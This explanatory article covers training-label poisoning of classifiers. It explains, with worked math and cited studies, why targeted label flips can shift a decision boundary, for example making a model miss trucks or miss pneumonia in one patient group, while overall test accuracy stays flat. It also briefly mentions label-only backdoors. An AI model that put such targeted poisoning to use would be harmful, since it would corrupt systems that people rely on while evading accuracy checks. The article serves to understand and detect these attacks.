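# Why test accuracy can stay flat while a classifier's decision boundary drifts under training-label poisoning

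## Classifiers, decision boundaries and poisoned labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a street recording as "car" or "truck", or a chest X-ray as "pneumonia" or "no finding". It learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input with a label naming its class. Label poisoning is the deliberate corruption of some of those labels without changing the inputs. Developers usually judge a model by its clean-test accuracy, the share of correctly labelled, held-out examples that it classifies correctly. A model trained on poisoned labels can have the same clean-test accuracy as one trained on unpoisoned labels and still classify some inputs differently.

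Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 recordings of Melbourne intersections. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme then changed 48 truck labels in the training data to "car" and trained again. Both models classified 87.6% of the test recordings correctly, but the second classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars over three training runs. Dahme puts that share at roughly zero for the reference model, which was trained the same way on labels believed to be correct.

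The rarity of trucks partly explains the identical scores, since getting every truck wrong would lower accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. But if the reference model had recognised nearly all the trucks, losing them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the reference model was already mistaking many trucks for something other than cars, or the second model did better on other classes. Dahme gives no class-by-class results that would show which. The exact figures also deserve some caution, because one row of the results lists 192 flipped truck labels when the training set held only about 182 trucks.

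Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) break their results down by group in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. Their network classified breast tissue as dense or non-dense, using a dataset of about 192,000 mammograms. In one experiment, they took a random third of the images and, within it, changed the label from "dense" to "non-dense" for 30% of the patients in the milder of the two dense categories. On correctly labelled test images from that third, the share of dense cases that the model detected fell from 0.916 to 0.910, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.106. However, the network's features for dense images shifted towards those for non-dense images.

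In another experiment, Stanley and colleagues made the same change only to images from Fujifilm scanners, which were 2.7% of the total. Detection fell from 0.923 to 0.750 on Fujifilm images but barely changed on images from Hologic scanners (0.915 to 0.914), which supplied 89% of the data. The likely reason is that a network can identify the scanner from the image and associate the wrong labels with it, whereas no visible feature distinguishes a random third. The study gives no overall accuracy, but the extra missed cases would be about 0.2% of all images, a change that could easily go unnoticed in an overall figure.

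### From a score to a boundary

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier in which to follow what a label does. It describes each input by a list of numbers x, the features, and has two classes, coded 0 and 1. From the features it computes a score, w·x + b. The weights w set how much each feature counts and in which direction, and the bias b raises or lowers all scores alike. The sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability p that the input belongs to class 1:

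p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 4 gives 0.982, and a score of −4 gives 0.018.

Training means finding good values for w and b, usually measured by the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. For a single example, the loss is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if the label is 0. An optimiser adjusts w and b in small steps until the average over the training set stops falling, usually with a penalty added to keep the weights small. Training treats whatever labels are in the label file as correct, so poisoned labels change the loss that the optimiser minimises.

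The model predicts class 1 when p is above 0.5, which happens when the score is positive. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes, those with w·x + b = 0. It is a straight line with two features and a flat surface with more. The weights set its orientation, and for given weights the bias sets its position. In a neural network the boundary can curve, but the last layer typically does much the same calculation on features that the earlier layers compute. Wrong labels can therefore move the boundary by changing the final weights, the features, or both.

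The cut-off of 0.5 is a convention. A developer who prefers another threshold t moves the boundary to w·x + b = log(t / (1 − t)) without changing the parameters. Stanley and colleagues set their threshold on a separate validation set, aiming for 10% false alarms. The model trained with label errors in a random third detected 91.0% of the dense cases in that third when the validation labels were correct, but 82.6% when they contained the same kind of error as the training labels. Much of the protection in that experiment came from calibrating the threshold on clean validation labels.

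To test the finished model, the developer runs it on examples that weren't used in training and measures its accuracy, the fraction that fall on the correct side of the boundary. Accuracy counts a class 1 example as correct whether the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, while the log loss used in training is lower at 0.99.

### What one changed label does

Take a training example of class 1 to which the model gives a score of 4. With its correct label, its loss is −log 0.982, or about 0.018. Now change the label to 0 and leave everything else alone. The loss becomes −log 0.018, about 4.018. The difference is 4, the score itself, and this holds for any example:

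−log(1 − p) − (−log p) = w·x + b

Flipping a label from 1 to 0 adds that example's score to the total loss, and the optimiser can reduce this added term only by lowering the score. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) treat relabelling this way for logistic regression with a weight penalty. They subtract the example's old loss term, add the new one, and look for the new minimum.

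The gradient of the example's loss determines how strongly the example pulls on the parameters. For the log loss, the gradient is (p − y)x with respect to the weights and p − y with respect to the bias, where y is the label. Under the correct label, p − y is −0.018, so the example exerts almost no pull because the model already fits it. Flipping the label changes p − y to 0.982, which reverses the pull and makes it about 55 times as strong. A label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore pulls much harder than the correct label it replaced. For an example right on the boundary, where p is 0.5, a flip reverses the pull without changing its strength.

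That force is limited because p − y cannot exceed 1 in size. At a score of 4, about 55 correctly labelled examples balance one mislabelled example with the same features. This is why a few wrong labels may have little effect in a dense region of correct ones, while 48 flips among about 182 trucks could have a large effect.

Individual predictions can be fragile even when overall accuracy is steady. Yang and colleagues found that, for many test inputs, relabelling a particular set of under 2% of the training examples would reverse the model's prediction. Their method estimates which examples to relabel for each input. When it proposed a set, retraining confirmed the reversal in 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset. In a separate test, they relabelled a growing share of the training data, and accuracy did not noticeably decline with up to 30% of it relabelled.

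### Kinds of flips

The flip rate is the share of training labels that have been changed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the whole training set or a single class. Dahme's 48 flips are 0.5% of all training labels but about 26% of the labels in the truck class.

Symmetric flips change labels at random at the same rate in every class. One-sided flips change labels at random in only one class. Targeted flips are chosen to make the model err on a particular class, group or input. These categories can overlap. Dahme's flips were both one-sided and targeted, because Dahme drew the 48 trucks at random from a single class and picked that class to make the model fail on it.

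*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that change only the labels from attacks that alter the inputs. It also separates untargeted attacks, which aim to degrade the whole model, from targeted ones, which try to preserve its general performance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the attempt to degrade the whole model "availability poisoning". According to the taxonomy, this causes a large drop in accuracy and similar metrics, so developers can usually detect it by monitoring them, and an attacker who uses label flipping may need to flip a large percentage of the data to achieve it. Monitoring accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to detect attempts to degrade the whole model, but a poor way to detect a targeted attack, such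 as one that makes the model fail only on trucks.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes target damage, the harm to the inputs under attack, from collateral damage, the harm to all other inputs. A stealthy attacker wants to keep collateral damage near zero. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 126 poisoned points produced a 74% error rate in one subpopulation, while accuracy outside it stayed similar to the clean model's. The attacker adds new mislabelled points and leaves existing labels unchanged, so the attack is closely related to label flipping but not an instance of it.

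### Poisoning, honest error and access to labels

Poisoning differs from ordinary annotation error in intent, which the label file does not record. Honest errors are often far from symmetric, too. Stanley and colleagues mention less experienced radiologists at a hospital that serves one population, and language models that misread reports in some languages. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, point to policing that concentrates on poorer neighbourhoods and so skews crime data, and to underdiagnosis among patients with worse access to care. To study the effect of such errors, they flip a chosen share of the positive training labels in one disadvantaged group and test on data without the bias.

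Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, did almost the same thing and described it as an attack. Using 26,684 chest X-rays, they changed "pneumonia" to "no finding" for between 5% and 100% of the positive images in one age or sex group, and left the test sets correct. The models then missed more pneumonia in the targeted group, but they report that overall performance held up. This is plausible for a small group, but a large rise in missed cases among all female patients would raise the overall miss rate unless the rate for male patients fell enough to offset it. A table of error rates by group would expose the attacks, which they call undetectable, if the test labels were correct and each patient's group were recorded. They argue more convincingly that medical datasets already contain so many labelling errors that deliberate ones may not stand out.

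The same label file and training recipe give the same distribution of models whether the label errors are deliberate or accidental, so research on label noise is directly relevant to poisoning. However, an attacker can concentrate the errors where they do the most damage, which an honest annotator has no reason to do.

Many people can change labels without handling the inputs. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) names two common routes, crowd-sourced annotation and knowledge distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's labels. The paper studies label-only backdoors, where changed labels alone make a model respond to a hidden trigger in the input. Users also supply labels when a spam filter or moderation system retrains on their reports. Dahme adds anyone with write access to the annotation files, such as a compromised vendor or an insider. Documented poisoning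 of deployed systems is rarer than this list might suggest, and the incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involved models that kept learning from incoming data.

### Parameters, boundary and accuracy

The cases above involve the model's parameters, its decision boundary and its clean-test accuracy, which need to be distinguished. The parameters are the numbers learned in training, such as w and b in logistic regression or the weights, often millions of them, in a neural network. The decision boundary is a set of inputs that depends on the parameters and the threshold. Clean-test accuracy is the fraction of one finite set of examples that the model classifies correctly.

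A classifier's parameters can change without moving its decision boundary. Doubling w and b together, for instance, makes every probability more extreme but leaves every prediction at the 0.5 threshold unchanged. The boundary can also move without changing test accuracy, either because it crosses a region that contains no test examples or because the move corrects as many test predictions as it spoils; a short proof makes this exact. In Dahme's experiment, the boundary clearly moved, since the two models classify trucks differently, but the score did not change. It is less clear whether the boundary moved in the random-third mammogram experiment. The features shifted and the detection rates hardly changed, but similar rates don't establish that the two models classified each image the same way.

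A fall in accuracy on the same test set, however, is evidence that the decision boundary has changed. Two models with fixed parameters can score differently only if they disagree on at least one input in the set, and if they share a design, that disagreement means their parameters or thresholds differ. The fall is not evidence of poisoning in particular, because retraining on the same labels with a different random seed can also change the score.

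## How far a boundary can move before accuracy changes

Suppose a developer runs a reference model and a second model on the same correctly labelled test set. Some examples both models get right, some both get wrong, and the rest only one of them gets right. Call the share that only the second model gets right the gains, G, and the share that only the reference model gets right the losses, L. The other examples count equally towards both scores, so

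accuracy of second model − accuracy of reference model = G − L

Disagreement, D, is the share of inputs to which the two models assign different classes. If there are only two classes, models that differ on an example cannot both be wrong about it. Every disagreement is then either a gain or a loss:

D = G + L

The gap in accuracy between the two models therefore depends on the difference between G and L, while their disagreement depends on the sum. Equal scores mean only that G equals L. With three or more classes, both models can also misclassify the same example differently, as when one calls a bus a truck and the other calls it a tram. This adds to their disagreement without changing the gap in accuracy.

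Two classifiers can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on many predictions. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) studied ProPublica's COMPAS data, which is used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They found the most accurate linear classifier, then searched for a nearly equal one that disagreed with it as much as possible. A classifier only 1% less accurate gave different predictions for over 17% of the people. By the two equations above, about 9% of the predictions changed from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. They searched for the worst case on the training data, so ordinary retraining needn't produce that much disagreement.

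Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same cancellation without searching for it. Compression usually means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed language model and its original on the same questions. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Across the 145, the median share of questions that changed between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh points out that exact ties happen more easily on small tests. These models differed because of compression rather than poisoning, but the equation for accuracy holds whatever the cause of the difference.

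Engineers who update deployed models already track new errors separately from corrected ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the new errors "negative flips", meaning changed predictions, not flipped labels.

### How much two accurate models can disagree

If two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates:

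D ≤ e₁ + e₂

Two models with 95% accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of inputs. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove this for any number of classes in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric proof for two classes. It represents each model's predictions and the true labels as lists of zeros and ones. The distance between the two prediction lists cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the true list, just as one side of a triangle cannot be longer than the other two combined.

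The models reach the bound only if they never err on the same example. With two classes, the exact figure is

D = e₁ + e₂ − 2o

where o is the share of examples that both get wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) considers models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of examples; at most, they could both be wrong on 5%. For two classes, that puts disagreement at 14% under independence and at 5% when the errors overlap as much as possible. The two accuracies are the same in both cases.

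Real networks often disagree much less than the bound allows. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same network five times on CIFAR-10, changing only the randomness in training. The networks averaged 91.7% accuracy, and any two disagreed on about 8% of test images, roughly half the 16.7% that the bound allows. Disagreement fell to zero when the researchers fixed the starting weights and data order and trained on a CPU. On GPUs, which don't always repeat a calculation exactly, the networks still disagreed on 3.7% of images. No one had poisoned these labels, so disagreement with a reference model is not in itself a sign of poisoning.

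The bound is reassuring for very accurate models, since two models with 99.5% accuracy can disagree on at most 1% of inputs. But it applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test set. It doesn't limit how often the models disagree on images from a hospital's new scanner or on one small group of patients.

### What each changed prediction costs

The equations can be used to calculate gains and losses after the boundary has moved. Predicting them requires knowing how clearly each input belongs to its class. Let η(x) be the probability that an input with features x belongs to class 1. A sharp photograph of a car may have an η near 0 or 1, while a blurred one may be closer to 0.5, because some similar images show cars and others show trucks.

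If an input x belongs to class 1 with probability η(x), a classifier that predicts class 1 at x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and one that predicts class 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The best classifier, h*, picks the more likely class at every x. Its error rate, R*, is the lowest that any classifier can achieve with the same features, and it is above zero whenever the classes overlap.

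Now take another classifier, h. Wherever h agrees with h*, it has the same chance of error. Wherever it disagrees, its chance of error is the larger of η(x) and 1 − η(x) instead of the smaller, a difference of |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over all inputs gives

R(h) − R* = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{h(X) ≠ h*(X)} ]

Here E is the average over inputs, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) use this formula in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* to study how quickly a classifier's error approaches the best possible error as training data grows.

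For example, take 100 inputs that each have a 60% chance of belonging to class 1 (η = 0.6). The best classifier assigns them all to class 1 and gets about 60 right. A classifier that assigns them all to class 0 gets about 40 right. The two disagree on all 100 inputs, but the second loses about 60 correct predictions and gains about 40, so it gets only about 20 fewer right.

A real reference model is rarely the best possible classifier. For any starting classifier h₀, with predictions coded as 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives

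R(h) − R(h₀) = E[ (2η(X) − 1) · (h₀(X) − h(X)) ]

Where h and h₀ disagree, an input adds to the error if h₀ chose the likelier class and reduces it if h₀ chose the less likely one. When h₀ is h*, no input can reduce the error, and the formula becomes the earlier one.

### Four ways accuracy can stay flat

The change in error depends on how many inputs switch predicted class, how much each switch affects the error, and whether some switches correct mistakes. In four situations, therefore, a boundary can move a long way without changing accuracy.

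A decision boundary can move through a region that contains no inputs without changing any predictions. Accuracy on a normal test set then stays the same, and the old and new classifiers agree on every test input. The move matters only if inputs later arrive from that region, because conditions have changed or someone has constructed them on purpose.

The boundary can also move through ambiguous data. If every switched input has η between 0.45 and 0.55, each switch raises the probability of error on that input by at most 0.1, so switching 10% of all predictions raises the overall error by at most one percentage point. Audibert and Tsybakov assume that the share of inputs with η within t of one half, excluding exact ties, is at most C₀t^α for constants C₀ and α. If a model switches its predictions only on such inputs, the excess error is at most 2C₀t^(1+α). With α = 1, halving t cuts this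 limit to a quarter, because it halves both the maximum share of switched inputs and the maximum error each one adds. *Minimax convergence rates of a binary plug-in type classification procedure* (2026) separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones in the same way, for a classifier whose inputs are random paths through time.

Gains and losses can also cancel across different regions, but only if the starting boundary was not optimal, meaning the best of all possible classifiers. That can be a much higher standard than the best model of a given type. Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. Two opposite corners contain only class 1 and the other two only class 0, so a point's position determines its class without ambiguity. A classifier with no restriction on its shape could get all 100 right, but no straight line gets more than 75. Four linear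 classifiers reach 75, each misclassifying a different corner. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, which is as much as the bound allows.

Finally, the affected class or group can be so small that overall accuracy barely changes, even if every switched prediction goes from correct to incorrect. Dahme's trucks, for example, make up only 2.7% of the recordings. Unlike a boundary move through an empty region, this kind causes errors on inputs that the model will actually receive.

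### Two classes on a plane

Suppose two classes of equal size have Gaussian inputs centred at (0, 5) and (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1.25 in every direction. The best boundary is the diagonal line halfway between the centres. Each centre is 3.54 units, or 2.83 standard deviations, from that line.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If a class's centre is on the correct side of the boundary and d standard deviations from it, a share Φ(−d) of that class falls on the wrong side. The lowest possible error is therefore Φ(−2.83), or 0.23%. *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* (Lee and Wang, 2012) gives the same result as Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations.

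Now shift the line by s standard deviations towards one centre without turning it. One class loses ground and the other gains it:

R(s) = ½Φ(−d + s) + ½Φ(−d − s)

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derive this formula for classes on a single axis, where an attacker adds crafted training points to push the boundary. With s = 0.5, the error rises from 0.23% to 0.52%. Over 100,000 inputs, the classifier would be expected to lose about 380 correct predictions and gain 95, a net loss of 285.

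Tilting the line raises the error even less. If the line turns by 20 degrees about the midpoint between the centres, each centre's distance from it is multiplied by cos 20°, falling from 2.83 to 2.66 standard deviations, and the error rises to 0.39%. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the error of any linear rule for two such classes, including one that shifts and tilts at once. The error depends only on each centre's distance from the boundary and which side it lies on.

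That increase is small, but far from the midpoint the boundary has moved a long way. At 20 units from the midpoint along the original line, the tilted line is 6.8 units away, almost the distance between the two class centres. The models assign different classes to points between the lines, but the clouds have practically no data that far out.

Accuracy is much more sensitive to a boundary shift when the classes overlap. When each class centre is one standard deviation from the best boundary, the lowest possible error is 15.87%. Shifting the boundary by half a standard deviation then lowers accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, ten times as much as before. The table compares the cases.

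| Distance from each centre to the best boundary | Change to the boundary | Error before | Error after | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 standard deviations | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | 0.23% | 0.52% | 0.48% |
| 2.83 standard deviations | Tilt of 20 degrees | 0.23% | 0.39% | 0.28% |
| 1 standard deviation | Shift of 0.1 standard deviations | 15.87% | 15.99% | 2.42% |
| 1 standard deviation | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | 15.87% | 18.77% | 12.09% |

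Accuracy holds up for different reasons in the two settings. When the classes are far apart, few predictions switch because few inputs lie near the boundary. Those inputs soon become fairly easy to classify, though, and at half a standard deviation from the best boundary the likelier class has a probability of 0.94. When the classes overlap, many more predictions switch, but the inputs are more ambiguous, and at the same distance the likelier class has a probability of only 0.73. The net loss of accuracy is about 60% of the disagreement in the first setting and 24% in the second.

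Suya and colleagues compared how far apart the classes were in real datasets with how much poisoning raised the error of logistic regression. They added crafted points equal to 3% of the training data and used the results from the strongest attack they tested. The error rose by 1.8 percentage points for handwritten ones and sevens, whose class averages were 6.1 standard deviations apart along the model's weight direction. It rose by 33.1 points for the Enron spam dataset, where the averages were only 1.1 standard deviations apart.

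Separation is only part of the explanation. The Enron features also let the attacker add much more extreme points, relative to the distance between the classes, and the datasets in between did not follow the ranking perfectly. Suya and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation. Their attacks add examples, while flipping labels on existing inputs gives an attacker less freedom, so the 33-point increase should not be used to predict the effect of label flipping.

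Their analysis also includes attacks strong enough to reverse the sign of the weight, which make the model swap the two classes however well separated they are. In the one-dimensional version of the well-separated example above, the error would rise from 0.23% to 99.77%.

### Why small moves cost so little

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, explains the small numbers in the table. Let φ be the height of the standard normal curve. The slope of the error as the boundary shifts is

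R′(s) = ½φ(d − s) − ½φ(d + s)

At s = 0 the two terms are equal and the slope is zero. On the best boundary the two classes are equally dense, so a tiny shift gains almost as many inputs as it loses. The second derivative at zero is d·φ(d), which gives

R(s) − R(0) ≈ ½ · d · φ(d) · s²

The accuracy loss grows with the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts the loss to about a quarter. For s = 0.5, the approximation gives a loss of 0.26 points in the well-separated case and 3.0 in the overlapping one, compared with exact figures of 0.29 and 2.9.

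The old and new boundaries disagree on a share of inputs approximately equal to φ(d)·s, which, unlike the accuracy loss, grows in direct proportion to the shift. Dividing the loss by this share gives about d·s/2, which goes to zero as the shift gets smaller. In the overlapping case, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation changes 2.4% of predictions but lowers accuracy by only 0.12 points. A developer who compared predictions one by one would see a change 20 times as large as the change in accuracy.

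The factor φ(d) measures how many inputs have a small margin (distance to the decision boundary). *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that when compression changes a model's parameters, the density of margins near zero determines how many of its decisions change.

The square law is not peculiar to straight lines or to two classes. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification*, prove a general version while studying classifiers trained with some labels missing. Let θ₀ be the parameters that give the best classifier and v a small change to them. Under smoothness conditions,

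R(θ₀ + v) − R* ≈ ½ vᵀHv

where H is a matrix that records how strongly each combination of parameter changes moves the boundary. A combination that does not move it, to a first approximation, adds nothing to this term. Only the parts of the boundary where two classes tie for most likely count. If a third class is likelier than both, shifting the balance between the two has no effect on the prediction.

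Lee and Wang give a concrete example of parameters that don't matter, extending a 1975 result by the statistician Bradley Efron. They place the two class centres along the first feature, so that the other features carry no information about the class. For equal classes and n training examples, the expected excess error is approximately

φ(Δ/2) / (4Δn) · (σ₀₀ + σ₂₂ + … + σₚₚ)

Each σ measures how much one fitted parameter varies from one training set to another. The term σ₀₀ belongs to the bias, whose errors shift the boundary. The terms from σ₂₂ onwards belong to the weights on the uninformative features, whose errors tilt it. The formula omits σ₁₁, the variance of the first weight. Changing that weight makes the probabilities more or less extreme, but with equal classes a small error in it does not move the boundary, to the accuracy of this formula. Label flips that mainly changed the first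 weight could therefore alter the model's confidence a great deal while barely reducing its accuracy.

The figures so far assume that the reference model's boundary starts at the optimum. If it instead starts half a standard deviation away, with the same overlapping classes, moving it another tenth in the same direction lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, ten times the drop from the first tenth away from the optimum. Moving it back toward the optimum raises accuracy. If it moves back a full standard deviation, it ends up half a standard deviation on the other side of the optimum, and the error is the same 18.77% as at the start. The two models then have the same accuracy but disagree on 24.2% of inputs. The shifted model corrects the reference model's errors on 12.1% of inputs and makes new errors on another 12.1%.

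A reference model trained on limited data will usually be somewhat off the optimum. Whether poisoning then lowers, raises or doesn't change accuracy depends partly on which way the flipped labels push the boundary. The square law is therefore a good guide to small changes in a well-fitted model, but it doesn't guarantee that small changes are harmless to accuracy in every model.

### When one small class fails

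The Taylor expansion describes small moves. The limit for a small class holds even if the model gets every example in that class wrong. Let the class make up a fraction β of the test set, and let a be the model's accuracy on that class and r its accuracy on everything else. Overall accuracy is

βa + (1 − β)r

If poisoning reduces a to zero and r does not fall, the first term drops by βa and the second does not drop, so overall accuracy falls by at most βa. Since a cannot exceed 1, the fall is at most β.

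Dahme says this limit holds for any model and any attack, but the proof needs the condition on r. If an attack on trucks also made the model newly misclassify 5% of the cars as trucks, those errors would lower accuracy by another 4.2 points, because cars are 84.4% of the recordings. Dahme also defines β as the class's share of the training data, but the limit depends on its share of the test set. The two are equal only if both sets have the same mix of classes.

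Under the more precise limit, βa, a class the model already handles badly is even easier to lose unnoticed. If the model recognises only half the trucks, losing all of them lowers overall accuracy by 1.35 points instead of 2.7. Improvement on the other classes can offset this loss. Overall accuracy stays level if r rises by βa/(1 − β), which is about 1.4 points in this example.

The proof gives the same limit for any subset of examples, not only a class, as long as accuracy on the remaining examples does not fall. The subset could be images from one scanner or patients in one age group. The limits add up for groups that don't overlap, so a model could fail completely on ten groups that each make up 0.2% of the examples and lose at most two percentage points of accuracy.

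The limit depends on how the developer computes the score. Ordinary accuracy weights each class by its size. If the developer instead averages the accuracies of Dahme's six classes equally, misclassifying every truck can lower the score by up to 16.7 percentage points.

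## What flipped labels do to a model's parameters

The examples so far moved the boundary by an arbitrary amount and measured the effect on test accuracy. Flipped labels move it by an amount that depends on how many labels change in each class. Training treats the recorded labels as correct, so the calculation of this amount starts with the probability that a recorded label is 1.

### The class probability after flipping

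Let η(x) again be the probability that an input x belongs to class 1. Suppose someone flips each class 1 label with probability ρ₁ and each class 0 label with probability ρ₀, without looking at the input. The file can then show a 1 for two reasons: the input belongs to class 1 and kept its label, or it belongs to class 0 and lost it. Adding the two probabilities gives

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁)η(x) + ρ₀(1 − η(x)) = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)η(x) + ρ₀

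Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) build their theory on this formula in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives it again for a different family of training objectives.

Symmetric flips have the same rate ρ in both classes, so the formula becomes (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

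η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − ½)

As long as ρ is below one half, η̃ is above one half exactly where η is. The same classifier is therefore best for both the flipped and the correct labels, so the ideal boundary doesn't move and only the confidence falls. With 20% symmetric flips, an η of 0.99 becomes 0.794, and no input can have a probability above 0.8 or below 0.2.

With K classes, suppose that a share α of labels changes and that the new labels spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. If p_k is the true probability of class k, its probability in the flipped labels is

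q_k = (1 − αK/(K − 1)) · p_k + α/(K − 1)

The most likely class stays the most likely as long as the factor in front of p_k is positive, which is true when α is below (K − 1)/K. That limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. With ten classes and α at 90%, every label is equally common whatever the true class, so the labels carry no information about it.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that neural networks can reach the best possible accuracy at any symmetric flip rate below this limit. The proof assumes that the network is consistent, meaning that its estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the training set grows without bound. With a finite dataset, accuracy can fall well before the flip rate reaches the limit. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon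 and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after randomising the labels to protect privacy. In one setting, 57% of the labels were still correct and the network classified 79% of the test images correctly, compared with 91.7% for a different network that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained on the original labels.

### Unequal flip rates move the threshold

When the two rates differ, η̃ no longer crosses one half where η does. Setting η̃ to one half and solving for η gives the new crossing point, provided that ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1:

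η = (½ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Let η be the probability that an input's true label is class 1. If 20% of class 1 labels are flipped and no class 0 labels are, the best classifier for the flipped labels predicts class 1 only where η is above 0.625. At 40% the threshold is 0.83, and at 50% it reaches 1. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) prove that the best classifier still ranks inputs by η and that only the threshold changes.

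Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625 changes predictions only for inputs with η between those values. If the classes are well separated, there may be almost no such inputs. An input with an η of 0.99 keeps its prediction until 49.5% of class 1 labels are flipped.

The formula also limits the damage. An input with η between the two thresholds has an error probability of 1 − η before the flips and η afterwards. The ratio of the two is highest at the new threshold, where it is 0.625/0.375, or 1.67. Flipping 20% of one class can therefore raise the error of the ideal classifier by at most two thirds. Priebe and colleagues quote the general version from a 1992 paper by Gábor Lugosi, in which the error is multiplied by

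1 + 2|ρ₁ − ρ₀| / (1 − 2·max(ρ₀, ρ₁))

This value is an upper limit on the error, which reaches it only if every ambiguous input sits right at the new threshold. The paper instead presents it as the value the error approaches as training data grows.

Since η̃ rises whenever η does, flipping labels at fixed rates doesn't change the ranking of inputs. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a gamma-ray astronomy paper, concludes that the ideal scoring function can therefore still be learned directly from the flipped labels. It offers the same trade-offs between detections and false alarms as before, and the developer only has to find the right cut-off, for which a small set of correctly labelled examples may be enough. This helps explain why clean validation labels protected Stanley and colleagues' mammogram model so well.

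A developer who knows the flip rates can correct for them without any clean labels. In the 20% example, an input with an η of 0.5 has an η̃ of 0.4, so the developer could lower the cut-off to 0.4. Natarajan and colleagues get the same result during training by weighting mistakes on examples labelled 1 by 0.6 and mistakes on examples labelled 0 by 0.4.

### Parameter compensation

Flipped labels change a logistic regression model through its weights w and bias b. Scaling both by the same positive number leaves the boundary in place. The boundary moves if they change in different proportions or if the weights change relative to one another.

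In parameter compensation, the weights and bias change together to fit the flipped labels, while most or all predictions on clean data stay the same. The simplest example has two equally common inputs, x = −1 and x = +1. The true label is 1 for 99% of the inputs at +1 and for 1% of those at −1.

With one weight w and one bias b, logistic regression can match any pair of probabilities at the inputs +1 and −1. To produce a probability p, it needs a score of log(p / (1 − p)). The score is b + w at +1 and b − w at −1, so w is half the difference between the two scores and b is half their sum.

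With correct labels, the scores are log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 at +1 and −4.60 at −1, which gives w = 4.60 and b = 0. Flipping 20% of the labels in each class changes the probabilities to 0.794 and 0.206 and the scores to 1.35 and −1.35, so w = 1.35 and b = 0. The weight falls by 70%, but the boundary stays at zero.

If 20% of class 1 labels are flipped and the rest stay correct, the probability falls to 0.792 at +1 and to 0.008 at −1. The scores are then 1.34 and −4.82, which gives w = 3.08 and b = −1.74. The boundary is at −b/w, or 0.57. The table adds two higher flip rates and gives accuracy and log loss on correctly labelled data.

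| Labels flipped | w | b | Boundary | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0.056 |
| 20% in each class | 1.35 | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0.244 |
| 20% in class 1 only | 3.08 | −1.74 | 0.57 | 99% | 0.151 |
| 40% in class 1 only | 2.75 | −2.36 | 0.86 | 99% | 0.291 |
| 50% in class 1 only | 2.64 | −2.66 | 1.01 | 50% | 0.380 |

In the third row, the weight falls by 1.52 and the bias by 1.74. These changes nearly cancel at x = −1, where the score drops by only 0.22, but add up at x = +1, where it drops by 3.26. Both parameters have to change because the flips altered many of the labels at x = +1 and hardly any at x = −1.

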